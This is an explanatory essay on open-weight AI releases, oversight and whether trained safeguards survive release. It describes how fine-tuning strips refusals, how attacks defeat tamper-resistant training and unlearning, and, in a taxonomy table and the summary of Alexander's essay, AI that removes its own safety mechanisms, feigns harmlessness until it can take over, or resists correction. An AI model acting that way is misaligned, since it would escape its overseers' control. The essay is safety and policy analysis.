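# Open-Source AI, Unsupervised Development and the Case for Oversight

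## What is an open AI system, and what does oversight mean?

Open-source artificial intelligence is AI that anyone may use, study, change and share. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces the idea to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose founders held that people have a right to run, study, modify and pass on the programs they use. Developers around the Netscape browser and the Linux operating system coined the term "open source" for these ideals in the late 1990s. In AI, people now use "open" for anything from a complete research project to a single downloadable file. One side of a long-running debate argues that such releases, and AI development without institutional oversight in general, make harmful systems easier to produce. The strength of that argument depends on what a developer releases and who examined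 the system before its release.

### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned.

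The other parts matter too, and each lets its holder do something different. Training code records how the developer prepared the data and ran the training, so someone with only this code can learn the method but cannot ask the model questions. An outsider with the training data can check it for bias, private information or copyrighted text, and can build a similar model from scratch if they also have the code and a great deal of computing power. Someone with the weights and the inference code that loads and runs them has a working model and can alter it.

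A model by itself only answers. To make it act, a programmer adds software that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls "scaffolding". This code connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer, then feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. A model with scaffolding is an agent. One commercial agent, Manus AI, searches the web, develops software and makes online purchases. Scaffolding is ordinary code, and a programmer can write it for a downloaded model or for one accessed over the internet.

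Releasing an AI model's weights is very different from releasing ordinary source code. Anyone can turn the source code of a web browser into a working browser on a home computer, but the source code of an AI model produces nothing without data and computing power. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing the weights gives away the result of that spending, while publishing only the code does not.

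OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of these two downloadable models took 2.1 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. That equals about 240 years on a single chip. The trained model is a 60.8-gibibyte file that runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, partly because OpenAI compressed most of its 117 billion weights to 4.25 bits each.

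People who can download a model cannot always run it, though. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4.25 bits each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of nineteen such chips. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that altering the largest models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, so mostly well-resourced groups can do it.

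### Open-source, open-weight and the degrees between

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must also provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This information must list all the publicly available data and where to get it, but the developer need only provide a full description of data it cannot lawfully share.

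The security writer Bruce Schneier objects to that last allowance in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). He argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data programs the model, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that it wants open-source AI to exist in fields where the law restricts sharing data, such as medicine, and Schneier grants that it has a point.

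Most of the well-known "open" models do not meet even the laxer standard. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. Meta's Llama models are the usual example. Meta supplies the weights and the code to run them, but withholds the training code and restricts use through its licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source in its title.

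The distinction also matters more in practice than it used to. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, models that were only open-weight were downloaded more often than open-source ones for the first time.

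A yes-or-no label hides a lot, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has a finer scheme. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components that a developer might publish and sort releases into three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", needs the model's design, its final weights, test results and basic documentation.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model.
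- Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code that processed them, a full research paper and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

Under White and colleagues' framework, every required component must carry an open licence, and a single restriction on use disqualifies the release. By that rule GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, is open, and BLOOM, from the BigScience project, is not, because its licence forbids certain uses. The framework's classes measure how complete a release is, but each component's licence is either open or not. White and colleagues therefore warn against reading the framework as treating openness as a spectrum. Tse and colleagues read both it and the Open Source Initiative's definition that way, which is slightly imprecise.

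Still, models differ in how much outsiders can do with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks them from least to most open. Outsiders cannot use Google's Flamingo at all, and they can use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through its own application. Anthropic's Claude 4 also takes requests from other people's programs, and OpenAI lets customers adapt GPT-5 without giving them the weights. All of these are closed models. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1. BLOOM also comes with data and code, under its restrictive licence, and the most open models have everything public and no restrictions. The step from GPT-5 to Llama 4 matters most for control, because outsiders no longer have to go through the developer's service to use the model.

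### Fine-tuning and the two kinds of safeguard

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and a university might use texts in a language that the original developer neglected. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 answers generated by a stronger model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that customising a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one, and expects the gap to widen.

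Developers also use fine-tuning to make models safer. A base model has learned to continue text of every kind, so developers fine-tune it on human judgements of good and bad answers until it tends to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. They may also leave hazardous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some biological knowledge for gpt-oss, or train the model to resist known tricks for getting round its refusals. These methods all build safeguards into the model's weights.

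Other safeguards operate outside the model. Suppose a user asks a closed chatbot for help writing a computer virus. The model may refuse because of its training. A filter may also block the question before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the user. A monitoring system may flag the account, and staff may then close it. The filters, monitoring and staff are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them. OpenAI points out that a company building a product on gpt-oss may therefore need to add its own protections to match those in OpenAI's services. The downloaded model still has its training to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can remove this with further training.

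### What a developer gives up on release

A developer that releases a model's weights loses the ability to monitor how people use it. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. Users can run an open-weight model wherever they like, and the developer can't see their requests. This privacy is a large part of the appeal for hospitals and banks with confidential records. The developer also can't stop abusers by banning their accounts, since a downloaded model needs no account.

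Users of an open-weight model choose whether to update it. If Anthropic finds a flaw in a closed model, it can correct the version it hosts, and every user gets the correction. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but the flawed copies keep working for everyone who doesn't, and products built on those copies have the flaw too.

A company can shut down a closed model in a day, but the most it can do to withdraw an open-weight model is ask websites to remove the file. Removal puts off many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI made even this step largely pointless for its Mixtral 8x7b model by releasing it over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.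 NTIA notes that BitTorrent's designers built it so that no one party could control it.

The developer can still, in principle, sue those who break its licence. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that this is very effective, and cite reports that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in Meta's terms.

A company that keeps a model closed can open it later, but it cannot reverse an open release because people can easily copy the files. This is true of harmless and dangerous models alike. Any check that depends on being able to stop a release must therefore happen beforehand, so some developers widen access in stages or limit it to selected researchers.

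### Three kinds of oversight

Oversight is review of AI development or release by someone with the authority to question or stop it. The reviewer may work for the developer, outside it, or in government.

In internal review, people within the company must approve a model before its release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The company's Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that even this version stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability. Internal reviewers have the great advantage of seeing everything, but they work for the company that wants to release the product.

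In an outside audit, an independent expert examines the developer's claims, much as an accountant from another firm checks a company's books. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that trying out the public chatbot is not enough, and that auditors should verify safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", which can include the model's internals, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance, from lower levels at which the auditor relies on what the company chooses to provide to a highest level at which the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches level one, and levels three and four are not yet feasible. The outside experts who commented on OpenAI's test methods for gpt-oss did something weaker than an audit, since OpenAI adopted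 some of their recommendations and declined others.

Public regulation backs the review with a government authority that sets binding rules and can punish those who break them, as a food inspector can close a restaurant kitchen. The authority's reach depends on the law in force. A 2023 US executive order imposed reporting duties on developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Brundage and colleagues see audits as a complement to government. They think audits would keep the public from having to rely on companies "grading their own homework" or wholly on the expertise of officials.

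### Development without oversight

Development is unsupervised when nobody outside the project has the authority to question or stop it. The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which means training on unlabelled data. Some unsupervised developers are hobbyists, such as a teacher who fine-tunes a small open-weight model on a gaming computer to write quizzes in Welsh. Others are anonymous, such as someone who uploads an image generator for a new cartoon style under a made-up name. Companies that answer to no outside reviewer also count, such as a start-up that sells dentists a chatbot for booking appointments that only its own engineers have tested.

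The first two groups produce widely downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from users with no known affiliation drew 33.8% of downloads on Hugging Face, about twice the share of models from China (17.1%) or the United States (15.8%). Unaffiliated users are not necessarily anonymous or reckless. The study also describes a growing number of people and groups who compress, adapt and repackage models that others trained, so a popular upload by an individual may be based on a large company's model.

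A model's openness does not determine how much oversight it receives. OpenAI put gpt-oss through internal review and outside comment before publishing the weights, while closed developers use some systems only internally, and outsiders know little about them. Large companies that release weights can also go unchecked. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2025 Meta published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that no common standard required one. They describe a situation in which one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

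## Why were free code and missing oversight thought to lead to harmful AI?

Computer security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, partly because companies are more likely to fix publicly known flaws. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) tried to do the same for AI in *Unethical Research*. They knew of hundreds of papers on making an intelligent machine safe but none on making a malevolent one, so they wrote general guidelines for that. They examine in detail how closed source code and the absence of an oversight board would help somebody build such a machine. They mention free code only as a concession, in a section that mostly argues against secrecy.

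### The case against secret projects

Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want a malevolent AI, including armies, governments, criminals, doomsday cults and careless people who deny that AI is risky. They don't estimate how numerous or capable each kind is. They think much of the method for building such an AI is to do the opposite of ordinary safety advice. The builder connects the system to the internet without testing it, gives it everyone's personal data, sets it goals that nobody has checked, and puts it in charge of power stations or weapons.

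The authors imagine an oversight board of AI experts who would read every research proposal and decide whether it involves ordinary AI or might lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that could solve problems of any kind. They compare this oversight with the restrictions on human cloning and biochemical weapons. They think a board is very unlikely to completely prevent the creation of an uncontrolled system, but they expect it to at least slow the work down.

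A group that wanted a malevolent AI would try to keep a global oversight board from forming. It could stir up a false controversy, like those among the public over evolution and climate change, or bribe one small country to stay out of the treaty. Pistono and Yampolskiy think it is reasonable to assume that at least one such attempt would succeed. This is a problem for their remedy, because a board that fails when a single country stays out offers little protection.

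Closed code helps the same group hide its work behind copyright, patents, trade secrets or "national security", and a board can't screen a project it can't see. The authors add that closed software is less secure than free software, and that intelligence agencies have tampered with it. They call the very existence of non-free software and hardware unethical, though they admit that a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely.

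They turn to the danger of free code only after this. They write that distributing open-source AI code widely may allow more people without technical skill to turn a safe AI product into a malevolent one. They call the remedy "unclear". More people reading the code might mean more chances to fix problems, since historically more people have wanted to repair systems than to damage them, but terrorists and criminals still find new security holes. In the next paragraph, they welcome the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit that promised to share its work, as "a promising step in the right direction".

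Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, had already sorted the ways in which an AI could become dangerous by their cause and timing. These are some of his examples:

| What makes the AI dangerous | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody's deliberate act | An army builds a robot soldier, or an employee sabotages the code | A hacker alters the system, or a user orders it to commit a crime |
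| A mistake | The designers give it goals that clash with human values | It misunderstands a command |
| Its surroundings | People run a program of unknown origin, such as one decoded from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Its own development | It improves itself and starts to pursue goals of its own | It removes its safety mechanisms, or pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

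Free distribution matters most for deliberate misuse after deployment. Yampolskiy imagines hackers flipping one sign in the goal of a cancer-curing system, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases. He also expects off-the-shelf "just add goals" software that buyers could give any goal. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain their own copy without breaking into a system.

He considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind because its designer can also build in every other kind of fault. He concludes that once AI is widespread, little could be done about it. But AI can be widespread without being open. The operator of a closed chatbot with millions of users can still cut a user off.

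### The argument over OpenAI's founding

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's first co-chairs, announced the organization in December 2015. They told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI to be widespread, and Altman expected OpenAI's work to be "open source and useable by everyone" even if it surpassed human intelligence. Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

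The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this interview the same month in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, and argued that Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. If anybody could control the first superintelligent AI, even a villain, he thought humanity would be doing better than it had any right to expect. He described instead a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Because skipping the tests saves time, Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which might come from the best researchers all joining the careful side. Publishing everything would remove that head start, because Dr. Amoral could download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good was still testing. The least careful developer would then determine how soon the AI was switched on.

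Alexander's argument depends on two stated assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to far beyond human ability so quickly that nobody has time to respond. The other is that a powerful AI is difficult to control and may resist correction. He grants that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because wide distribution stops any one owner from gaining too much power. Several companies have advanced side by side in the years since 2015, which is closer to his slow case, but this doesn't settle what would happen with systems well above human ability.

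OpenAI's leaders took the objection more seriously than their interviews suggested. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, summarised the essay for Musk without disputing it. Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science.

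OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange during its legal dispute with Musk as evidence that he had never expected it to open-source its most advanced AI. In the same email, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes" (reprinted from the court case in Internal Tech Emails, *Steve Jobs and hiring*, 2026).

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race between them becomes closer. If making an AI safe takes six months after the rest of the work is done, a developer with a two-year lead can accept the delay and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would fall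 behind somebody less careful. A safety measure that made the AI run a hundred times slower would cause the same problem. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check. If different developers build on the same published code, their AIs may all have the same flaw.

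He gives a simple model of how the number of missing ideas affects small groups. It assumes that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who share only with one another finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and all of them with probability *q*^*k*. If *ry* = 0.1, *n* = 100 and *k* = 5, the group is about 128,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If others have already published four of the five ideas, the group is only about 10.5 times as likely to succeed.

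Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it includes only ideas. Where computing power limits progress, he expects openness to favour those who already have money and hardware. Computing power does limit progress on today's leading AI models, so published code alone doesn't help a lone developer much. Published weights let other people match the released model but not overtake it.

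Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the near term. He thought outsiders might improve safety work in particular, because a developer can fool itself about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities. He also considered starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had suggested in private, but objected that nobody can rely on openness as protection against a monopoly if the developer can take it back. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety disagreed among themselves, and many of them feared concentrated power.

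### Why computer security favours openness

Pistono and Yampolskiy argue against closed code partly on the basis of a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, which the users can change, should be secret. A good door lock works the same way, because a burglar who owns an identical lock still cannot open the door.

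Advocates of open source read too much into Kerckhoffs' principle. Under it, designers should assume that the enemy knows the system, but they don't have to publish it. In Kerckhoffs' day, there was also hardly any difference between a system's design and the working device. *Increased security through open source* (2008) therefore asks whether the principle also covers a modern program's implementation, which is much harder to get right than its design.

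People usually justify publishing code with Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which means that if many people read a program, one of them will soon spot the mistake. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, think AI developers can learn from the security field, where many companies now invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay them for what they find. Hall and colleagues admit that hiding a well-built system may make an attacker's job harder, but they object that companies come to rely on the hiding and that it keeps out people who would help. They also repeat Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness improves security only if people actually study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly.

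In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) turned this folk wisdom into a mathematical model. Good hackers look for flaws to report, and bad hackers look for flaws to exploit or sell. Each hacker picks one system to examine. A hacker's chance of being the first to find a flaw is their skill weight divided by the total weight of all the hackers who picked the same system. In the model, only closed systems take effort to examine.

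A flaw is usually worth more to a criminal than to somebody who reports it, so criminals are more willing to make the effort to examine a closed system. Closed systems therefore attract a larger share of criminals than open ones do. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in an open system than in a closed one. Their proof requires at least some good hackers who can examine open systems without effort. They also measure security by who finds the flaw first, and assume that a good hacker's report leads to a repair.

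### Do the lessons carry over to weights?

The analogy with open-source software fails for model weights when a flaw needs repair. People who use a web browser want the corrected version because its flaws could harm them, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it is not the victim and has every reason to keep the old copy. Extra readers also help less, because researchers can test an open-weight model and study its internals but can't read through 117 billion numbers and point to the faulty line.

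Kerckhoffs' principle does apply to AI, but it supports a different conclusion from the one Pistono and Yampolskiy draw. A cipher stays secure after its machine is stolen because the key is kept elsewhere. An open-weight model has no such key, because its refusals are in the same file as its abilities and anyone with the file can change both. By Kerckhoffs' standard, a developer should not publish a dangerous model whose only protection is in the weights. A closed developer equally fails this standard if its safeguards would be useless once somebody stole the weights.

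Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had already warned against borrowing conclusions from computer security. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, when both OpenAI and its critics were using the language of software flaws. They ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. It helps defenders most if they didn't know about the danger, a good defence exists, and they can spread that defence easily.

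Software does well on this test because programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and users receive it over the internet. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace each building's lock system. Nuclear engineering does worse still. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries such as India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping anyone build better bunkers.

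Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. A software patch can't change people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Automatic detection helps, but attackers can use detectors too. The team behind Grover, a fake-news generator built to study the threat, used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

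Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately consider only the security benefits of publication. Their reasoning also suggests that the effect depends on the kind of misuse. Lessons from publishing software flaws may hold quite well when a model finds holes in software, because defenders can patch them, but they hold less well for impersonation or for help with making a virus that has no vaccine.

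The same framework explains why weights matter so much to people with few resources. Those who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not to do without it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific idea helps strong research groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since a strong one could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Pistono and Yampolskiy's fear about free code therefore applies better to free weights.

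### The argument as four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case against unsupervised release step by step, but together they supply the parts:

1. Some people want to build or use harmful AI systems.
2. A lack of skill and money now stops most of them.
3. The release of a capable model removes that barrier.
4. Oversight would have caught the danger before the release.

The list of eleven kinds of wrongdoer makes it plausible that some people want harmful systems, but it contains no numbers. Court cases and online posts asking for or selling altered models would be better evidence. If capable models had been freely available for years and few people had tried to misuse them, that would count against the premise, at least for crimes such as fraud, where the damage depends on how many people take part. With a weapon that could kill millions, a handful of people would be enough.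 Alexander's version of the argument doesn't depend on malice, because Dr. Amoral is only in a hurry.

Researchers can test whether lack of skill is the barrier by giving novices a hazardous task, or a harmless substitute for one, with and without a model's help. If unaided novices get stuck on steps that a model could explain, the premise holds. If they fail because they can't obtain the materials or a laboratory, a better explanation won't get them much further. If they succeed with only an ordinary search engine, lack of skill wasn't the barrier.

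Releasing a model removes the barrier only if people of modest means can strip out its refusals, run it, and then do something they couldn't do before. The release would not remove the barrier if the refusals survived a determined attack, if these people couldn't afford the hardware to run the most capable models, or if closed models gave the same help to anyone who phrased a request cleverly. A study of this question should also include people with intermediate skills, because complete beginners may fail with any model and experts may not need one.

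Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a developer may as well publish because a rival will soon publish something similar. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Reviewers have to predict what strangers will do with a model, which is harder than checking what it does now. The best evidence for oversight would be cases where a review found a dangerous ability, the developer changed or stopped the release, and later tests confirmed the danger. Harm from models that reviewers had approved, or from developers they could not reach, would count against oversight. Pistono and Yampolskiy themselves expected somebody to find a country outside the treaty.

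Even if all four premises are true, a release could still improve security overall, because defenders get the model as well. Musk and Altman were counting on this. A release helps defenders most when they couldn't have built the model themselves and can spread a defence quickly. But some defenders are large technology companies such as Facebook, which, Shevlane and Dafoe point out, employ many AI researchers and are the most likely to make the relevant discoveries on their own, so they may learn little from publication.

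## How can a released model be turned to harm, and can safeguards survive release?

Removing the refusals from today's open-weight models costs little. Running the largest models is expensive, though there are ways to avoid that expense. Researchers have looked for safeguards that stay in the weights whatever a new owner does, but nobody has yet shown one that withstands a determined attacker with the right data.

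### How a model loses its refusals

Trained refusals are the only safeguards a developer releases with a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the work burdensome.

Removing a released model's safeguards is currently easy, because refusal training comes late and leaves most of the model unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that called such a late addition a "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

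People also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training. A teacher who fine-tunes a small model to write quizzes in Welsh may end up with one that is more likely to give dangerous answers, and she would have no particular reason to check.

Once one person has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the altered copy, others can download it without repeating the work. People have already published thousands of these uncensored derivatives. A safeguard that stops 99% of attackers therefore does little good if any of the rest share the altered model.

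### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They sort the people who might misuse such a model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They run the model with existing software and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools to get round its refusals.
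- Skilled developers have one powerful machine and can use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a whole model, build agents around it and improve the complete system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model.

The last group can remove refusals and also add abilities that the released model lacked. According to Z.AI's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack software flaws, was 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Another organisation with similar resources could give a downloaded model the same kind of training. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most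 such an actor could get it to do, rather than by how it behaves at release.

They also think that the interaction between tiers matters more than any single tier, since a professional team can alter a model for ordinary users. A closed developer can at least try to admit some of these groups and turn others away, but anyone in the four groups can download a released model. Because the tiers sort people by means, they show who could misuse a model but not how many people in each tier would want to.

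### Who can run a large model?

Only one person has to alter a model, and only once, but everyone who wants to use the altered copy has to run it somewhere. This is an obstacle with the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which fill about 1.5 terabytes in their original form. Volunteers and companies also publish compressed versions, which need less memory but give worse answers. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the sizes of the versions published by one such company, Unsloth. The table adds the number of 80-gigabyte chips needed just to hold the weights.

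| Version of GLM-5.3 | Size in gigabytes | 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 1,508 | 19 |
| About 8.5 bits per weight | 801 | 11 |
| About 5 bits per weight | 467 | 6 |
| About 2.3 bits per weight | 217 | 3 |

Apple sells a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for a little over 10,000 euros, and Cornelißen thinks it could barely load the 467-gigabyte version. A keen amateur might pay that, but he thinks that in practice the full model is for hosting companies and firms with their own clusters of chips.

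From this, Cornelißen argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anybody who can afford the hardware could already have paid 20 dollars for access to a commercial model. That is fair as a point about raw ability, but it leaves out the commercial model's refusals and account bans. He grants that nobody can lock users out of a model they host themselves. He also mentions a volunteer programmer whose commercial model refused to analyse a security flaw in his own software. An open-weight model would have let the programmer do the analysis, and it would let an attacker do the same.

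The hardware barrier is also lower for people who rent. Featherless offers the model as an online service (*zai-org/GLM-5.3*, 2026), so its customers need no chips of their own, although they depend on a host that could in principle watch or refuse them. Those who want privacy can rent chips instead. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume a price of 4 dollars an hour for one Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At that price, nineteen would cost 76 dollars an hour and three would cost 12. Z.AI has also published a smaller related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion weights.

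So the people and groups who benefit most from release have some money and skill but could never have trained such a model themselves. They include university departments, hospitals and security firms, but also organised criminal gangs and small states' intelligence services. This is much the same middle group that Shevlane and Dafoe expected to gain most from publication. A lone beginner benefits less, usually having to use a smaller model, a heavily compressed one or a copy hosted by someone else. Hardware requirements therefore limit who can use a model by budget, regardless of their intentions.

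### Tamper-resistant training

If altering a released model were slow and expensive, fewer people could do it and the hardware barrier would matter more. The most direct attempt to make it so is tamper-resistant training. In many versions, the developer simulates the attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples, sees how quickly the copy learns them, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt will go more slowly. After many rounds, harmful fine-tuning should take nearly as much work as training a new model.

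The results depend heavily on who does the testing. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a small batch of examples. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that an attacker needs only dozens of examples and a few minutes.

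A likely reason for the gap is that each defence is trained against only a narrow range of attacks. An attacker can use different examples, a different learning rate or a different method of changing the weights, and defences that withstood one attack have failed against another. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks.

Casper and colleagues say that models that do withstand repeated fine-tuning also usually lose a good deal of general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left a well-known method called TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run, and because earlier testers had found that it damaged the model's writing and still didn't resist fine-tuning well. Developers competing for users have little reason to release a model like that.

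### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove a subject from a finished model while leaving everything else in place. Of its many versions, two are often used as the standard for comparison. Representation misdirection pushes the network's internal activity towards a random pattern when it processes text on the unwanted subject, and holds the activity steady for other text. Circuit breaking turns the activity on dangerous text in a direction unrelated to its original one, so that later parts of the network can't use it.

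Both can suppress a subject quite well as long as nobody retrains the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did slightly better than data filtering on multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Then they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, without trying to teach them biology, and the protection soon stopped working. Tse and colleagues cite another test in which as few as ten unrelated examples were enough.

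Unrelated articles can't teach a model about dangerous viruses, so if training on them brings that knowledge back after unlearning, it must have been in the model all along. The main criticism of unlearning is that it hides knowledge instead of removing it. An attacker only needs to recover the hidden knowledge, which is far quicker than teaching the model something new.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how little unlearning adds to data filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on text with the most heavily medical documents removed, then applied an unlearning method called representation misdirection to some of them. They then counted how many tokens (words or pieces of words) of medical papers each model needed to predict medical text as well as an ordinary model. Among models with about a billion weights, the one without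 unlearning needed 100,000 tokens and the one with it needed 150,000, each about the length of a novel.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a chatbot rewrite thousands of biology papers to make the facts wrong, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. The false papers slowed later attacks slightly at best, and training on them often raised the models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that the papers still taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess well on a multiple-choice test.

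### Filtering the training data

Because knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer can instead try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms. In the less strict version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents from the last part of training and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

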